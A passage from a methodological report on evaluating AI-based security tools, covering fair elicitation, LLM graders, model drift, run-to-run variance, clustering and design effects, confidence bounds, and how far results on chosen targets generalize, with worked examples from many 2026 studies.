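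More reasoning doesn't always help this much. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.7 points but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.1. Once reasoning was on, raising the token limit from 1,024 to 8,192 added at most 2.1 points for any of the four model families. At the medium setting, the models used only 7 to 20 percent of the tokens they were allowed, so a higher limit could hardly have changed their behavior. Evaluators should therefore report the tokens a tool used as well as its limit.

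A model that often runs out of tokens may not do better with a higher limit. In the security tests in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made little difference. Evaluators can check whether a higher limit would help by raising it on a few failed tasks and seeing whether the tool solves any of them.

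Prompts are harder to handle fairly. Evertz and colleagues count giving every model the same prompt as a pitfall, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. But if evaluators write a separate prompt for each model, they may work hardest on the one they favour. It is probably fairer to put equal effort into each tool's prompt. The company could try 20 prompts per tool on a set of practice flaws, choose the best one for each, and only then run the real test.

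The company will still know its own tool better than a rival's, so it may tune its own better. Schloegel and colleagues note that their review could not detect such uneven manual tuning, so it may be more common than the unequal computing resources they did find. The company could ask the rival's developers to check their tool's settings before the test and should report any changes they request.

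### Models that grade other models

Reading thousands of reports is slow, so evaluators often have a model decide which are correct. Such a grader makes mistakes, and they can distort a comparison even if it treats both tools alike. Suppose a share p of a tool's reports are correct. The grader accepts a share s of the correct reports and a share f of the wrong ones. The measured share of correct reports is then

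measured share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the grader accepts 95 percent of correct reports and 20 percent of wrong ones, it will shrink the gap between two tools without changing their order. For example, if 60 percent of tool A's reports and 50 percent of tool B's are correct, the grader will accept 65 percent of A's and 57.5 percent of B's. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 7.5, and A still ranks higher.

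Bias towards one tool distorts the comparison more. If tool B writes more convincing reports and the grader accepts 35 percent of its wrong ones, tool B's measured share rises to 65 percent and the two tools tie. The same could happen if the grader and tool B run on the same model.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) argues, from tests on clinical notes, that models are better at checking what a text contains than at noticing what it leaves out. If the same is true of code, an LLM grader might confirm that a patch contains a length check but miss a second place that needs one.

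Poor elicitation can also make a grader less accurate. In the same work, one grading prompt scored 0.546 with no reasoning and 0.669 with high reasoning effort on the same 151 pairs of notes. An evaluator who used different grader settings for two tools could mistake the effect of the settings for a difference between the tools.

Evertz and colleagues recommend that several people check a sample of the grader's decisions and report how often they agree. For a comparison, the sample should include accepted and rejected reports from each tool, because a single overall error rate would hide bias toward one tool. The checkers shouldn't know which tool wrote a report or what the grader decided.

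### Hosted models that change

Most evaluators use commercial models over the internet, and the vendor can update a model without changing its name. Chuniversiteit's *Potential threats to the validity of LLM-based software engineering research* explains that it can then be hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the researchers' method or from the new version of the model. If the company tested its old tool in March and its new one in September, any improvement could come from a model update, even if both reports give the same model name.

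Evertz and colleagues advise researchers to report the full model identifier, the date of access, and whether they used the web page or the programming interface, since the two may add different hidden instructions. Models that anyone can download also change. For example, Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini under the same name, though it published scores for both versions. The company comparing tools can at least keep a copy of the exact files for such models.

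For a hosted model, the best protection is to alternate between the two tools over the same days, so that an update affects both about equally. The company can also rerun a few of the old tool's tasks at the beginning and end of the test. A large change in those results would suggest that the model had changed, although a small change could be chance.

### When people use the tool

Some tools are meant to help security engineers rather than replace them. A company testing such a tool has to compare engineers who use it with engineers who don't, and engineers vary widely in skill. If the most eager engineers volunteer to try the tool, their group may find more flaws even if the tool is useless. The company should randomly assign engineers to work with or without the tool, ideally within groups of similar experience.

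Each engineer could instead work both with and without the tool, which removes most of the effect of differences in skill. But people learn during a study, so the order matters. Suppose everyone first searches one program without the tool and finds four flaws on average, then searches another with the tool and finds six. The tool seems to help them find two more flaws, but some of that gain may come from practice.

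Suppose a second group uses the tool first and finds five flaws with it, then five without it. Across both groups, the average is 5.5 flaws with the tool and 4.5 without, so the tool adds one. The engineers also found one more flaw on average in the second session than in the first, and the original design included that gain in the tool's apparent effect.

The company also needs to swap the programs between the two conditions, in case one program is easier. Even then, engineers who use the tool first may learn search methods from it and keep using them without it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Comparing only the first sessions avoids this problem, but differences in skill between engineers would again affect the results, so the company would need more people.

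User training is part of the setup too. An engineer with ten minutes of practice on an unfamiliar tool may work more slowly with it, while a month of practice might show a benefit. A study of beginners can't establish how much experienced users would gain, just as a model's score at low effort can't establish how it would perform at high effort.

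## How much a few targets and repeated runs can show

In the company's first test, its tool found 9 of 15 known flaws in five projects. Rerunning the same test could give a different number because the model might miss a flaw it had found before. The number could also change if the company tested other flaws from the same projects, or other projects. Repeating the test on the same 15 flaws shows only how much results vary from run to run.

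### Runs, flaws and targets

Runs differ because an LLM chooses its words partly at random. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) ran an agent twice to produce working PoCs for 100 Linux kernel flaws. The success rates were similar, at 56 percent in the first run and 52 percent in the second, but the agent reproduced 11 flaws only in the first run and 7 only in the second. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), three runs of Claude Code with the same setup repaired 84.8, 71.7 and 80.4 percent of the same flaws.

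Flaws in the same target vary in difficulty, and some targets are harder than others. While building its benchmark, *SEC-bench* (2025) used an agent to trigger known flaws. The agent succeeded on 9.7 percent of those in PHP and more than 66 percent of those in some other projects.

Suppose an evaluator draws k targets at random, then m flaws in each target, and runs the tool r times on each flaw. The variance of the average success rate is

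variance = T ÷ k + F ÷ (k × m) + R ÷ (k × m × r)

where T is the variance between targets, F the variance between flaws in one target, and R the variance between runs on one flaw. Only the last term contains r, so more runs reduce only that term.

If the average success rate is 50 percent, for example, with T = 0.05, F = 0.11 and R = 0.09, two attempts on the same flaw have a correlation of 0.64, which is what the two runs in *Patch-to-PoC* imply. The split between T and F is a guess. The standard error, the square root of the variance, shows how far a measured rate typically falls from the true one.

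| Design | Attempts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 targets, 3 flaws each, 1 run | 15 | 15.3 |
| 5 targets, 3 flaws each, 10 runs | 150 | 13.4 |
| 5 targets, 30 flaws each, 1 run | 150 | 10.6 |
| 50 targets, 3 flaws each, 1 run | 150 | 4.8 |

Unlimited runs on the original 15 flaws would still leave an error of 13.2 points. Adding targets reduces the error most because it adds both flaws and runs.

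In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit for ordinary programming problems. They gave 99 problems to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by about 14 percent for the median model and by at most 23 percent for any model. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all succeeded or all failed about 80 percent of the time. They used a setting that keeps randomness fairly low, and repetition would help more at a higher setting.

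Repeated runs can still be a good use of money when new flaws are expensive to prepare. Zhou and colleagues derive the most efficient number of runs per problem as

√((run variance ÷ problem variance) × (cost of a new problem ÷ cost of a run))

If the company ignores which target each flaw belongs to, the problem variance is T + F = 0.16. If preparing a flaw costs as much as 100 runs, the formula gives seven or eight runs per flaw.

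The evaluator should average the runs, because counting a flaw as solved if any run succeeds raises the score. In *Patch-to-PoC*, the two runs reproduced an average of 54 percent of the flaws, but together they reproduced 63 percent.

### FuzzAgent's nested experiment

When an LLM writes fuzz harnesses, results vary between runs for two reasons. The model writes different harnesses each time, and the fuzzer generates different inputs even with the same harness. In *FuzzAgent*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of variation with a nested experiment, which repeats one step within each repeat of another.

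They tested three LLM-based systems on up to 20 C and C++ libraries. For each system and library, they generated harnesses five times independently and merged the valid ones from each generation into a single program. They then fuzzed each merged program five times for 24 hours, which makes 25 trials per system and library. They counted the code branches that each trial reached and expressed the spread as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. These are the averages over the libraries:

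| System | Between harness generations | Between fuzzing trials of one harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| FuzzAgent | 10.07% | 1.28% |
| PromeFuzz | 10.13% | 5.17% |
| PromptFuzz | 12.96% | 2.63% |

For FuzzAgent on curl, the figures were 30.4 and 1.6 percent. A team that generated one curl harness and fuzzed it five times would get nearly the same coverage each time and might wrongly conclude that the system's results were stable. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the whole procedure, including the steps the LLM performs.

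PromeFuzz's developers reported 1.22 times the coverage of PromptFuzz, based on one harness generation per library. Lyu and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage. Over the 15 libraries both systems supported, PromeFuzz reached 0.95 times PromptFuzz's coverage and led on five.

They attribute the difference to variation between harness generations, but that probably explains only part of it. Random differences on 15 libraries partly cancel out in a total. If those differences are independent, the measured variation implies that the ratio between two single generations would typically vary by about 8 percent, whereas 1.22 is 28 percent higher than 0.95. The choice of model may also have mattered. Lyu and colleagues ran every LLM-based system with DeepSeek V3.2, and FuzzAgent's coverage rose by 18 percent when they switched it to GLM-5.2. Three members of the team also helped develop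 PromptFuzz, which did better in their comparison than in the original one.

The coverage results vary widely between targets, and the nested experiment doesn't measure this variation. PromeFuzz reached 45 percent fewer branches than PromptFuzz on libpng and 48 percent more on libjpeg-turbo. Repeating the harness generation more times would make both figures more precise, but it wouldn't show which is more typical of other libraries.

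### Studies that ran each configuration once

*Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) ran each condition once per code version and leaves three to five repetitions for future work. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* also ran each combination of agent, method and task once, and describes its results as observed differences rather than estimates of variation between runs. Codex's success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent with one of the tested methods, which gives the agent feedback on code coverage, but this is a gain of two tasks out of ten. In *Patch-to-PoC*, 18 of 100 flaws changed outcome between identical runs, so a gain of two could easily be chance.

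*AgentLens* (2026) repeated its test on only one of its five targets, where the tool found seven or eight confirmed vulnerabilities in each of five runs. All five runs used the same audit graph, a map of the target that guides the search, so the result doesn't show how much the findings would vary if the graph were rebuilt each time.

One run per flaw can still give a sound average if the study has many flaws from many targets, because the spread of results already includes the variation between runs. However, the evaluator can't tell how much of the spread comes from that variation, or whether the tool would find a particular flaw again. Zhou and colleagues suggest running each problem two or three times to estimate this and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

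### What 6,080 attempts on six targets are worth

A 2026 patching study made 6,080 attempts on six targets. If the attempts were independent, a success rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. But attempts on the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so each one adds less information than an attempt on a new target would.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is the share of total variance that lies between targets, and also the correlation between two attempts on the same target. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, estimated ρ at 0.39 for how long code changes submitted by AI agents waited to be accepted or closed. So about two-fifths of the variation was between repositories, even after adjusting for known differences between them.

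The survey statistician Leslie Kish described the resulting loss of precision as a design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. For n attempts spread evenly over k targets,

design effect = 1 + (n ÷ k − 1) × ρ

effective sample = n ÷ design effect

With 6,080 attempts, six targets and an assumed ρ of 0.2, each target has about 1,013 attempts. The design effect is 1 + 1,012 × 0.2, or about 203, and the effective sample is 6,080 ÷ 203, or about 30. The result changes a great deal with ρ:

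| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 6,080 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 547 |
| 0.05 | 52 | 118 |
| 0.2 | 203 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 406 | 15 |
| 0.64 | 649 | 9 |
| 1 | 1,013 | 6 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed k ÷ ρ, which is 30 here, however many attempts the researchers make. Doubling the attempts to 12,160 would increase it by less than 0.1.

The correlation of 0.2 may be too low if each target contributes only one flaw, because every attempt on a target then repeats the same task. Zhou and colleagues measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs on the same programming problem. The correlation would be lower if the attempts used very different models or prompts.

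For an effective sample of 30, the usual formula for a proportion gives a margin of error of about 18 points. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that using an effective sample size in this formula is only a heuristic. With six targets, the real uncertainty is probably larger, since six values give a poor estimate of how much targets differ.

Lyu and colleagues overlook clustering in their own significance tests, which treat the 25 trials of each system as independent. Where every FuzzAgent trial beat every PromeFuzz trial, the p-value is about one in a billion. But harness generation causes most of the variation, so the 25 trials provide only slightly more information than five independent trials would. If the tests had compared five averages per system, the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.008. FuzzAgent's clear leads would still pass the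 usual 0.05 threshold, but some narrow ones might not.

### Five successes out of five

Suppose the company draws five targets at random and its tool succeeds on all of them. It defined success beforehand as finding at least half of a target's known flaws. If the tool would succeed on a share p of all targets in the sampling frame, the chance of five successes in a row is p⁵. The exact one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5 percent:

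p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

At this confidence level, the company can conclude from the perfect score only that the tool succeeds on at least 55 percent of such targets, so the tool could still fail on almost half of them.

| Successes, with no failures | Lower bound |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

If the tool had failed on one of the five targets, the bound would be 34 percent. Running it a thousand times on each target would show more reliably whether it succeeds on that target, but the bound for five successes would stay at 55 percent because the company would still have only five targets.

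### Analysing results by target

A single average hides differences between targets, so evaluators should report the result for each one. Suppose the company runs both of its tools on a balanced set of six targets, with these results in percent of flaws found:

| Target | Old tool | New tool | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C/C++, small | 70 | 90 | +20 |
| C/C++, large | 75 | 80 | +5 |
| Python, small | 60 | 75 | +15 |
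| Python, large | 65 | 70 | +5 |
| Java, small | 35 | 30 | −5 |
| Java, large | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Average | 52.5 | 60 | +7.5 |

The table shows that both tools are weak on Java. Per-target rates can be very noisy when a target has few flaws, which is presumably why *AgenticRepair* (2026) gives rates only for projects with at least five flaws. The evaluator can still publish the raw counts for the others.

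The company can check how much the average depends on any one target by recalculating it with each target left out in turn. The new tool's average then ranges from 54 to 69 percent, and its lead from 5 to 10 points. Leaving out whole groups is also worthwhile, since leaving out both Java targets raises the tool's average to 79 percent. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on finding the causes of bugs in distributed systems, reports results for each system and with each system left out.

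The company can calculate a 95 percent confidence interval from the six target averages. For six values, the standard t interval is the mean plus or minus 2.57 times the standard deviation divided by √6. This gives 28 to 92 percent for the new tool's success rate and −2 to 17 percentage points for its lead.

The interval for the lead is much narrower because both tools were tested on the same targets. A hard target lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. Comparisons like this therefore shouldn't use the design effect for a single rate. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention, makes the same point about models that all answered the same prompts. The lead can still vary between targets, as it does here.

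The company can also get an interval by resampling whole targets, which is called the cluster bootstrap. It draws six targets from its six at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the flaws and runs of each target it draws. It calculates the average, repeats the whole process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages. Resampling individual attempts would treat them as independent. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), intervals from resampling whole repositories were up to 14 times as wide as those that assumed independence.

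With few targets, the cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. In a simulation in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) with 12 clusters, the bootstrap's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 91 percent of the time. With six targets, the bootstrap interval is roughly 30 percent narrower than the t interval. If the tool succeeds on every target, every resample gives 100 percent and the interval has no width, so the exact bound is a better choice.

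*VulnAgent-R2* (Meng, Wu and Wang, 2026) resamples by repository only for datasets with at least 50 repositories. One of its datasets has two, and the paper treats that dataset's interval as descriptive and claims no statistical significance for it.

### Fixed and random targets

The right interval also depends on which targets the claim covers. In a fixed-effects analysis, the claim covers only the targets tested, so differences between them are part of the result and don't add to its uncertainty. If the analysis also treats the set of flaws in those targets as fixed, variation between runs is the only remaining source of uncertainty, and repeated runs can make the result very precise.

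Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against one deliberately vulnerable server. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three of the server's services in 85 runs, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 77 to 91 percent for its success rate on that server. The interval doesn't show how often it would succeed on other servers. The runs were also not all independent, because one period of overload at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs.

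A random-effects analysis treats the targets as a random draw from a larger population. It models each target's success rate as the population average plus a random deviation, and the variance of those deviations adds to the uncertainty of the estimated average. It is appropriate for claims about new targets.

Pooling all runs as if they were independent is unsuitable both for generalizing to new problems and for describing the fixed set. When Zhou and colleagues pooled their own data this way, the interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

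None of these methods can correct for a biased selection of targets. Resampling only redraws the targets already chosen, and a random-effects model assumes that they came from the population at random. If the company took 59 targets from OSS-Fuzz and succeeded on all of them, the 95 percent bound would apply at most to programs in OSS-Fuzz. More data from OSS-Fuzz would narrow the interval, but it could narrow around the wrong value for web applications.

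Some claims don't require generalizing beyond the programs tested. A bank that wants to know whether a tool works on its own six programs can test all six. One confirmed finding shows that the tool can find that kind of flaw, and one clear failure disproves a claim that it always does. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their 112 bugs probably over-represent well-maintained projects, so the success rates may not hold elsewhere. But many patches stopped the PoC and still failed the developers' tests, which is enough to show that a PoC check alone can mislead. Estimating how often it misleads in other projects would require a sample of those projects.

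## Arguing beyond the chosen targets

An evaluator who draws targets at random from a sampling frame can calculate a margin of error for applying the result to the rest of the frame. Most evaluators of security tools pick their targets by hand, so they need another reason to expect the same result elsewhere. Social scientists who study single cases face the same problem, and their work helps distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

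### Generalizing from cases

Donald Campbell, who introduced internal and external validity, at first dismissed single-case studies as having "almost no scientific value". He later became one of their strongest defenders, as Flyvbjerg recounts in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006).

The methodologist Robert Yin distinguishes statistical generalization, which uses a sample to estimate a rate in a population, from analytic generalization. In analytic generalization, a researcher uses a case to support or challenge a theory about how something works, then uses the theory to identify other situations where the same thing should happen. BetterEvaluation, a website with guidance for evaluators, quotes Yin's view that case studies generalize "to theoretical propositions and not to populations". According to Yin, an analytic generalization is stronger if the researcher examines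 rival explanations and if further cases give similar results.

Shen and colleagues found on PatchBench that AI agents often add a check where a program crashes, even when the bug is elsewhere. How often agents do this may differ in other projects. But the finding supports the theory that an agent given a crash report tends to repair the place named in the report. If the theory is right, agents will tend to make the same mistake in any project where the crash and its cause are far apart.

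Without an explanation, an analogy between cases is little more than a guess. *Theories in Empirical Software Engineering* (Wieringa, Méndez and Prechelt, 2015) gives the example of a researcher who sees a few small companies run projects without a customer representative on site. Concluding that almost all small companies do the same would be "wishful/magical thinking". If the researcher can explain the absence by the companies' tight resources, there is at least a reason to expect it in other companies with tight resources.

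*Six strategies for generalizing software engineering theories* (Wieringa and Daneva, 2015) recommends theories that explain enough about a large enough class of cases, without having to be universal or complete. One strategy is to generalize from one laboratory result to another, as when an evaluator moves between benchmarks. Another is to start in the laboratory and gradually make the conditions more realistic, for example by moving from planted flaws to old real ones and then to live code. A researcher can also generalize about the components of cases, which should vary less than whole cases do. A database and a video player have little in common, but both may contain a function that copies data without checking its length. Another strategy is to study a large sample, which can reveal patterns that no single case shows.

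Evaluators of security tools commonly use eight arguments, and each needs a particular premise.

| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The sample represents the population | It resembles the population in whatever affects success |
| The targets are diverse | They include every kind that matters, with enough of each to show a difference |
| The targets are widely used | Less popular programs resemble them in whatever affects success |
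| The targets are hard, so easier ones should follow | Whatever makes a target hard for people also makes it hard for the tool |
| The same mechanism operates elsewhere | The mechanism really explains the result, and the new targets meet its conditions |
| The result repeats on a second dataset | The two datasets differ in ways that matter |
| Rankings survive even if scores do not | New targets affect all the tools about equally |
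| This is only a case study | The conclusions stay within the case |

### Representative, diverse or popular

Evaluators have to sample models as well as programs. For their tests on capture-the-flag machines, Al-Kaswan and colleagues wanted a "realistic cross-section" of the models a practitioner might use. They excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, and hand-picked ten from those that met all their criteria. The best, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35 percent of the intermediate steps on average, and they conclude in the abstract that "current agents remain limited". But the strongest models are often the most expensive, so the price cap may have excluded models that would have done better. The result applies to affordable models in one scaffold, with at most 60 steps per run.

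Bennett (2022), in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, warns that a case may look average because two rare features cancel out. A target program might have unusually confusing code, which lowers a tool's score, and unusually good documentation, which raises it. The tool would then get an average score for reasons that don't apply to most programs. Studying several apparently typical cases reduces this risk.

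Other evaluators argue that their results generalize because their tests are diverse. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) make this argument in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* about SecGent, which is not a testing tool but a system that helps models write secure code. They cite the diversity of their models, five programming languages and 31 types of weakness, but acknowledge that short, single-function tasks may not represent work on whole repositories.

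The evaluation of SecGent used only 8 to 13 tasks per language. With one model, SecGent's success rate in JavaScript was 9.1 percent below that of a rival method, mainly because it did worse on one task out of eight. A study that covers many languages can therefore still show very little about any one of them.

Success in five languages doesn't prove that a method will work in a sixth, so testing diverse targets is more useful for finding exceptions. GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts automatically, improved one model's results in Python but cut its success rate in Go by 79.4 percent. An evaluator who tested only Python would have missed this. A single clear exception is enough to disprove the claim that a method helps in every language.

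In *When Code Crosses Borders*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models introduce vulnerabilities when they translate code from one programming language to another. They believe that threats to external validity are "minimal within the scope of this work", partly because their languages are among the most popular in industry and their flaw types come from a list of the 25 most dangerous.

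Their results vary widely even within this set of popular languages. Models introduced vulnerabilities in 18.2 percent of translations from C or C++ to Rust, but in 45.9 percent of cases involving web vulnerabilities. Neither figure clearly predicts the rate for a less popular language. The researchers also excluded overly complex files, so their samples may not resemble typical code even in the languages they chose.

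Widespread use of a target makes a result important, but it doesn't make the target similar to other software. Lee and colleagues properly use this argument to show importance when they say that flaws in browser engines and the Linux kernel have a high impact because so many devices run them. If three programs run on 90 percent of a company's computers, the company can learn about most of its computers by testing those three, but it may learn nothing about the other 500 programs it uses.

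### Hard for whom?

A single well-chosen case can sometimes support a broad conclusion. Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case and gives the example of a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage. The clinic looked for a workplace that followed every safety rule, because if workers there had brain damage from solvents, workers in less careful places probably did too.

A hard target can play the same role for a security tool. If the tool succeeds there, it should succeed on easier targets, and if it fails on an easy target, it will probably fail on harder ones. Failure on a very hard target or success on a very easy one is much less informative, since almost any tool may get the same result.

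Lee and colleagues chose two browser engines and the Linux kernel, each with millions of lines of code. They explain that flaws in such systems are harder to find than simple input mistakes in ordinary applications. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 58 percent of their tasks overall, but that result alone does not show that Codex would do at least as well on a small business application.

But these targets are hard partly for reasons that affect people more than models. An engineer may need months to learn how a browser engine works, while a model can search the code quickly and has probably seen much of it in training, along with years of discussion of old bugs. Every flaw in SEC-bench Pro also produces a visible failure, such as a crash, which makes it easier to tell whether an attempt has worked.

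A small business application may lack all of these advantages. Suppose only managers are allowed to approve refunds above $500, but the program lets any employee approve them. A colleague who knows the rule could spot the mistake in minutes, but a model has no basis for flagging it if the rule isn't written anywhere it can read.

The capture-the-flag machines show the opposite mismatch. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose machines of low to moderate difficulty, but no model fully broke into any in preliminary tests. Models did best on machines with a familiar kind of web attack and worst on Fuzzz, where they had to search for hidden directories and recover a login key. The models' low scores don't show that they would fail at everything people find harder.

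Difficulty also varies between tools. Lee and colleagues found that Codex and Claude Code tended to solve different browser tasks rather than the same easy ones. Tasks cannot be ranked on a single scale of difficulty where success on one guarantees success on every easier one.

Flyvbjerg made a mistake of this kind. He studied the Danish city of Aalborg because rational urban planning seemed stronger there than anywhere else in the country. He reasoned that if powerful interests could override planning in Aalborg, they could do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the study, he discovered that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also unusually powerful. Aalborg was therefore extreme in two respects and could not support the conclusion he had planned to draw. The Linux kernel may be a similar case because it is unusually complex but also unusually well documented.

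Bennett adds that success on a tough test is most convincing when every rival explanation predicts failure. If a model triggers a difficult flaw that was published before its training ended, either skill or memory could explain the success. A difficult unpublished flaw would be a much tougher test of skill.

### The same mechanism and a second dataset

In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both of these arguments for VulnLens, a vulnerability detector for C and C++. An LLM first describes each function from seven perspectives, such as memory access and control flow, without being told whether the function is vulnerable. A separate model, trained on 1,000 labelled functions, then uses the code and the descriptions to predict whether it is.

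There is good evidence that the descriptions help. F1 rose from 69.9 percent with code alone to 77.2 percent with the descriptions. When Trad and colleagues shuffled the descriptions between functions during training, F1 fell to 66.8 percent, so the benefit depends on matching each description to the right function.

They also say the framework can be extended to other programming languages because it contains no language-specific rules. This removes one obstacle but doesn't show that the mechanism would work in other languages. Two of the seven perspectives deal with memory and object lifetimes, which cause many flaws in C but far fewer in Python. None covers who is allowed to perform an action, a common source of flaws in web applications.

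It is also unclear what makes the descriptions useful. Human reviewers found GPT-5.4's descriptions much more accurate than those of a smaller model, yet detectors trained with either set performed about equally well. If accuracy isn't what matters most, the researchers need to find out what does before they can say where else the descriptions will help.

Trad and colleagues then tested VulnLens on 500 functions from a second dataset, SecVulEval, without retraining it. Accuracy fell from 75.5 to 66.4 percent. About half the functions in each test were vulnerable, so guessing would score about 50 percent. VulnLens therefore lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Each test had about 500 functions, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

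The second test is useful because VulnLens still did better than guessing on functions it had not been trained on. But both datasets contain single C and C++ functions, and the researchers selected the same ten flaw types from each. They removed functions that appeared in both datasets only if the copies were exact. The result supports using VulnLens on other collections of such functions, with lower accuracy than in the first test. It is not evidence about Java or whole repositories, because the second dataset contains neither.

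A second dataset is most informative when it differs from the first in the property the claim is about. To support a claim about programming languages, for example, the evaluator should change the language and keep the types of flaw as similar as possible. If everything changes at once, a drop in the score will be hard to explain.

### When rankings survive

VulnLens scored lower on the second dataset, but its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro grew from 4.2 to 7.6 percentage points. Evaluators often argue more generally from results like this that the tools' ranking will hold even if their scores change. Al-Kaswan and colleagues, for example, say that using the same prompt for every model keeps relative comparisons valid.

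A simple model shows when this works:

score = tool effect + target effect + interaction

The tool effect is how good the tool is on average, and the target effect is how easy the target is for all tools. The interaction is how much better or worse this tool does on this target than those two effects would predict. When two tools run on the same target, the target effect cancels out of the difference between them, but the interaction remains.

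Suppose tool A averages 60 percent and tool B averages 50 percent. On a new target that lowers every tool's score by 20 points, A should score 40 percent and B 30 percent, so A stays ahead. If the target also suits B better than A, with an interaction of +8 points for B and −8 points for A, then A scores 32 percent and B scores 38 percent, and the order reverses.

Similarly, a shared prompt preserves the ranking only if it suits every model about equally well. The same is true of a shared scaffold, as the reversed ranking in SWE-Test showed.

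An evaluator can check for interactions by comparing the tools on each target or group of targets. SecGent ranked first or second in 19 of 20 combinations of four open models and five languages. This is better evidence for a stable ranking than its average score, although each result comes from few tasks. GEPA's gain in Python and collapse in Go are clear evidence of an interaction, and no average over the two languages would reliably predict its performance in a third.

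### Calling it a case study

Some evaluators avoid having to argue that their results generalize by calling their work a case study. This is reasonable if they draw conclusions only about the case. But *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?* (Gerring, 2004) defines a case study as an intensive study of one unit that aims to generalize to a larger set of units. Under this definition, researchers who do a case study still have to explain why the result should hold elsewhere. Dozono and colleagues needed such an explanation because they drew a general conclusion about training-data contamination from their case study.

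A case study can still help readers if it describes the case well. *Insights Towards Better Case Study Reporting in Software Engineering* (2024) stresses that readers need the context, findings and validity threats to judge where else a result might apply. For a security tool, the context should include the language and purpose of each program, how much it had already been tested, and what information the tool was given about the flaws.

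### Results that expire

A result may also not hold for later models. In their study of the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang, Park and colleagues found that Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly patched 33 of 63 flaws from 24 C and Java projects. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a retest on the same flaws.

The team tested ten combinations of four coding tools and five models, using the latest versions as of February 2026. Each agent received the code, an input that crashed the program and the crash log. It had up to three attempts and saw the error output after a failed one. Patches had to compile, stop the crash and pass the project's tests. Team members then read all 630 patches to decide which were correct.

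| Agent | Passed the automatic checks | Correct | Correct share of passing patches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, 2025 | 53 | 33 | 62% |
| Weakest combination, 2026 | about 60 | about 36 | about 60% |
| Best combinations, 2026 | about 56 | about 45 | about 80% |

The 2026 figures for passing patches are estimates calculated from the other two columns. They suggest that the weakest combination would have ranked slightly above the best ones on the automatic checks alone.

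The best result rose from 52 to about 71 percent of the flaws. Both Claude Code and the models had changed, so newer models may not explain the whole gain. Team Atlanta also ran each combination only once, so the best of the ten results was probably somewhat lucky. But even the weakest combination did slightly better than the 2025 agent. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because the full details of the flaws were not yet public. Once they are, it will be harder to tell better patching from memorization in retests.

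By February 2026, "AI agents correctly patch about half of these flaws" was already out of date. Statements that models can't do something are especially likely to go out of date, because one better model is enough to disprove them. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' phrase "current agents remain limited" has the same weakness. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.1, so readers need to know which agents were "current". A statement that a particular model found a particular flaw on a particular date remains true, although it may become less interesting.

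The automatic checks still accept wrong patches. In the 2025 study, 38 percent of the patches that passed them were wrong. In 2026, the share was about 20 percent for the best combinations and about 40 percent for the weakest. Team Atlanta found 145 wrong patches that had passed, across 34 of the 63 flaws. Most commonly, the patch changed the program's normal behaviour. In one type of case, the agent added a correct null-pointer check but also made the function return early and skip the rest of its work.

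These checks run one crashing input and the project's existing tests, so they accept a wrong patch if neither triggers its mistake. A better model may write fewer wrong patches, so the 20 percent figure will go out of date too, but this limitation applies to patches from any model.

Conclusions about what makes a tool better can also fail to carry over to other models. In the SecGent study, letting the system repair its code after generated tests failed raised the success rate by 4.8 points for Gemma4, 1.2 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 2.7 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Qwen scored lowest without this feedback and Sonnet highest, so the gain did not consistently rise or fall as models got better, and an evaluator could not have predicted one model's gain from the other two.

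Team Atlanta found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of coding tool, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues found the opposite for bug fixing. Both results could be right, because Team Atlanta compared four mature commercial tools, whereas the scaffolds in the bug-fixing experiment differed much more than its models did.

### One result in three wordings

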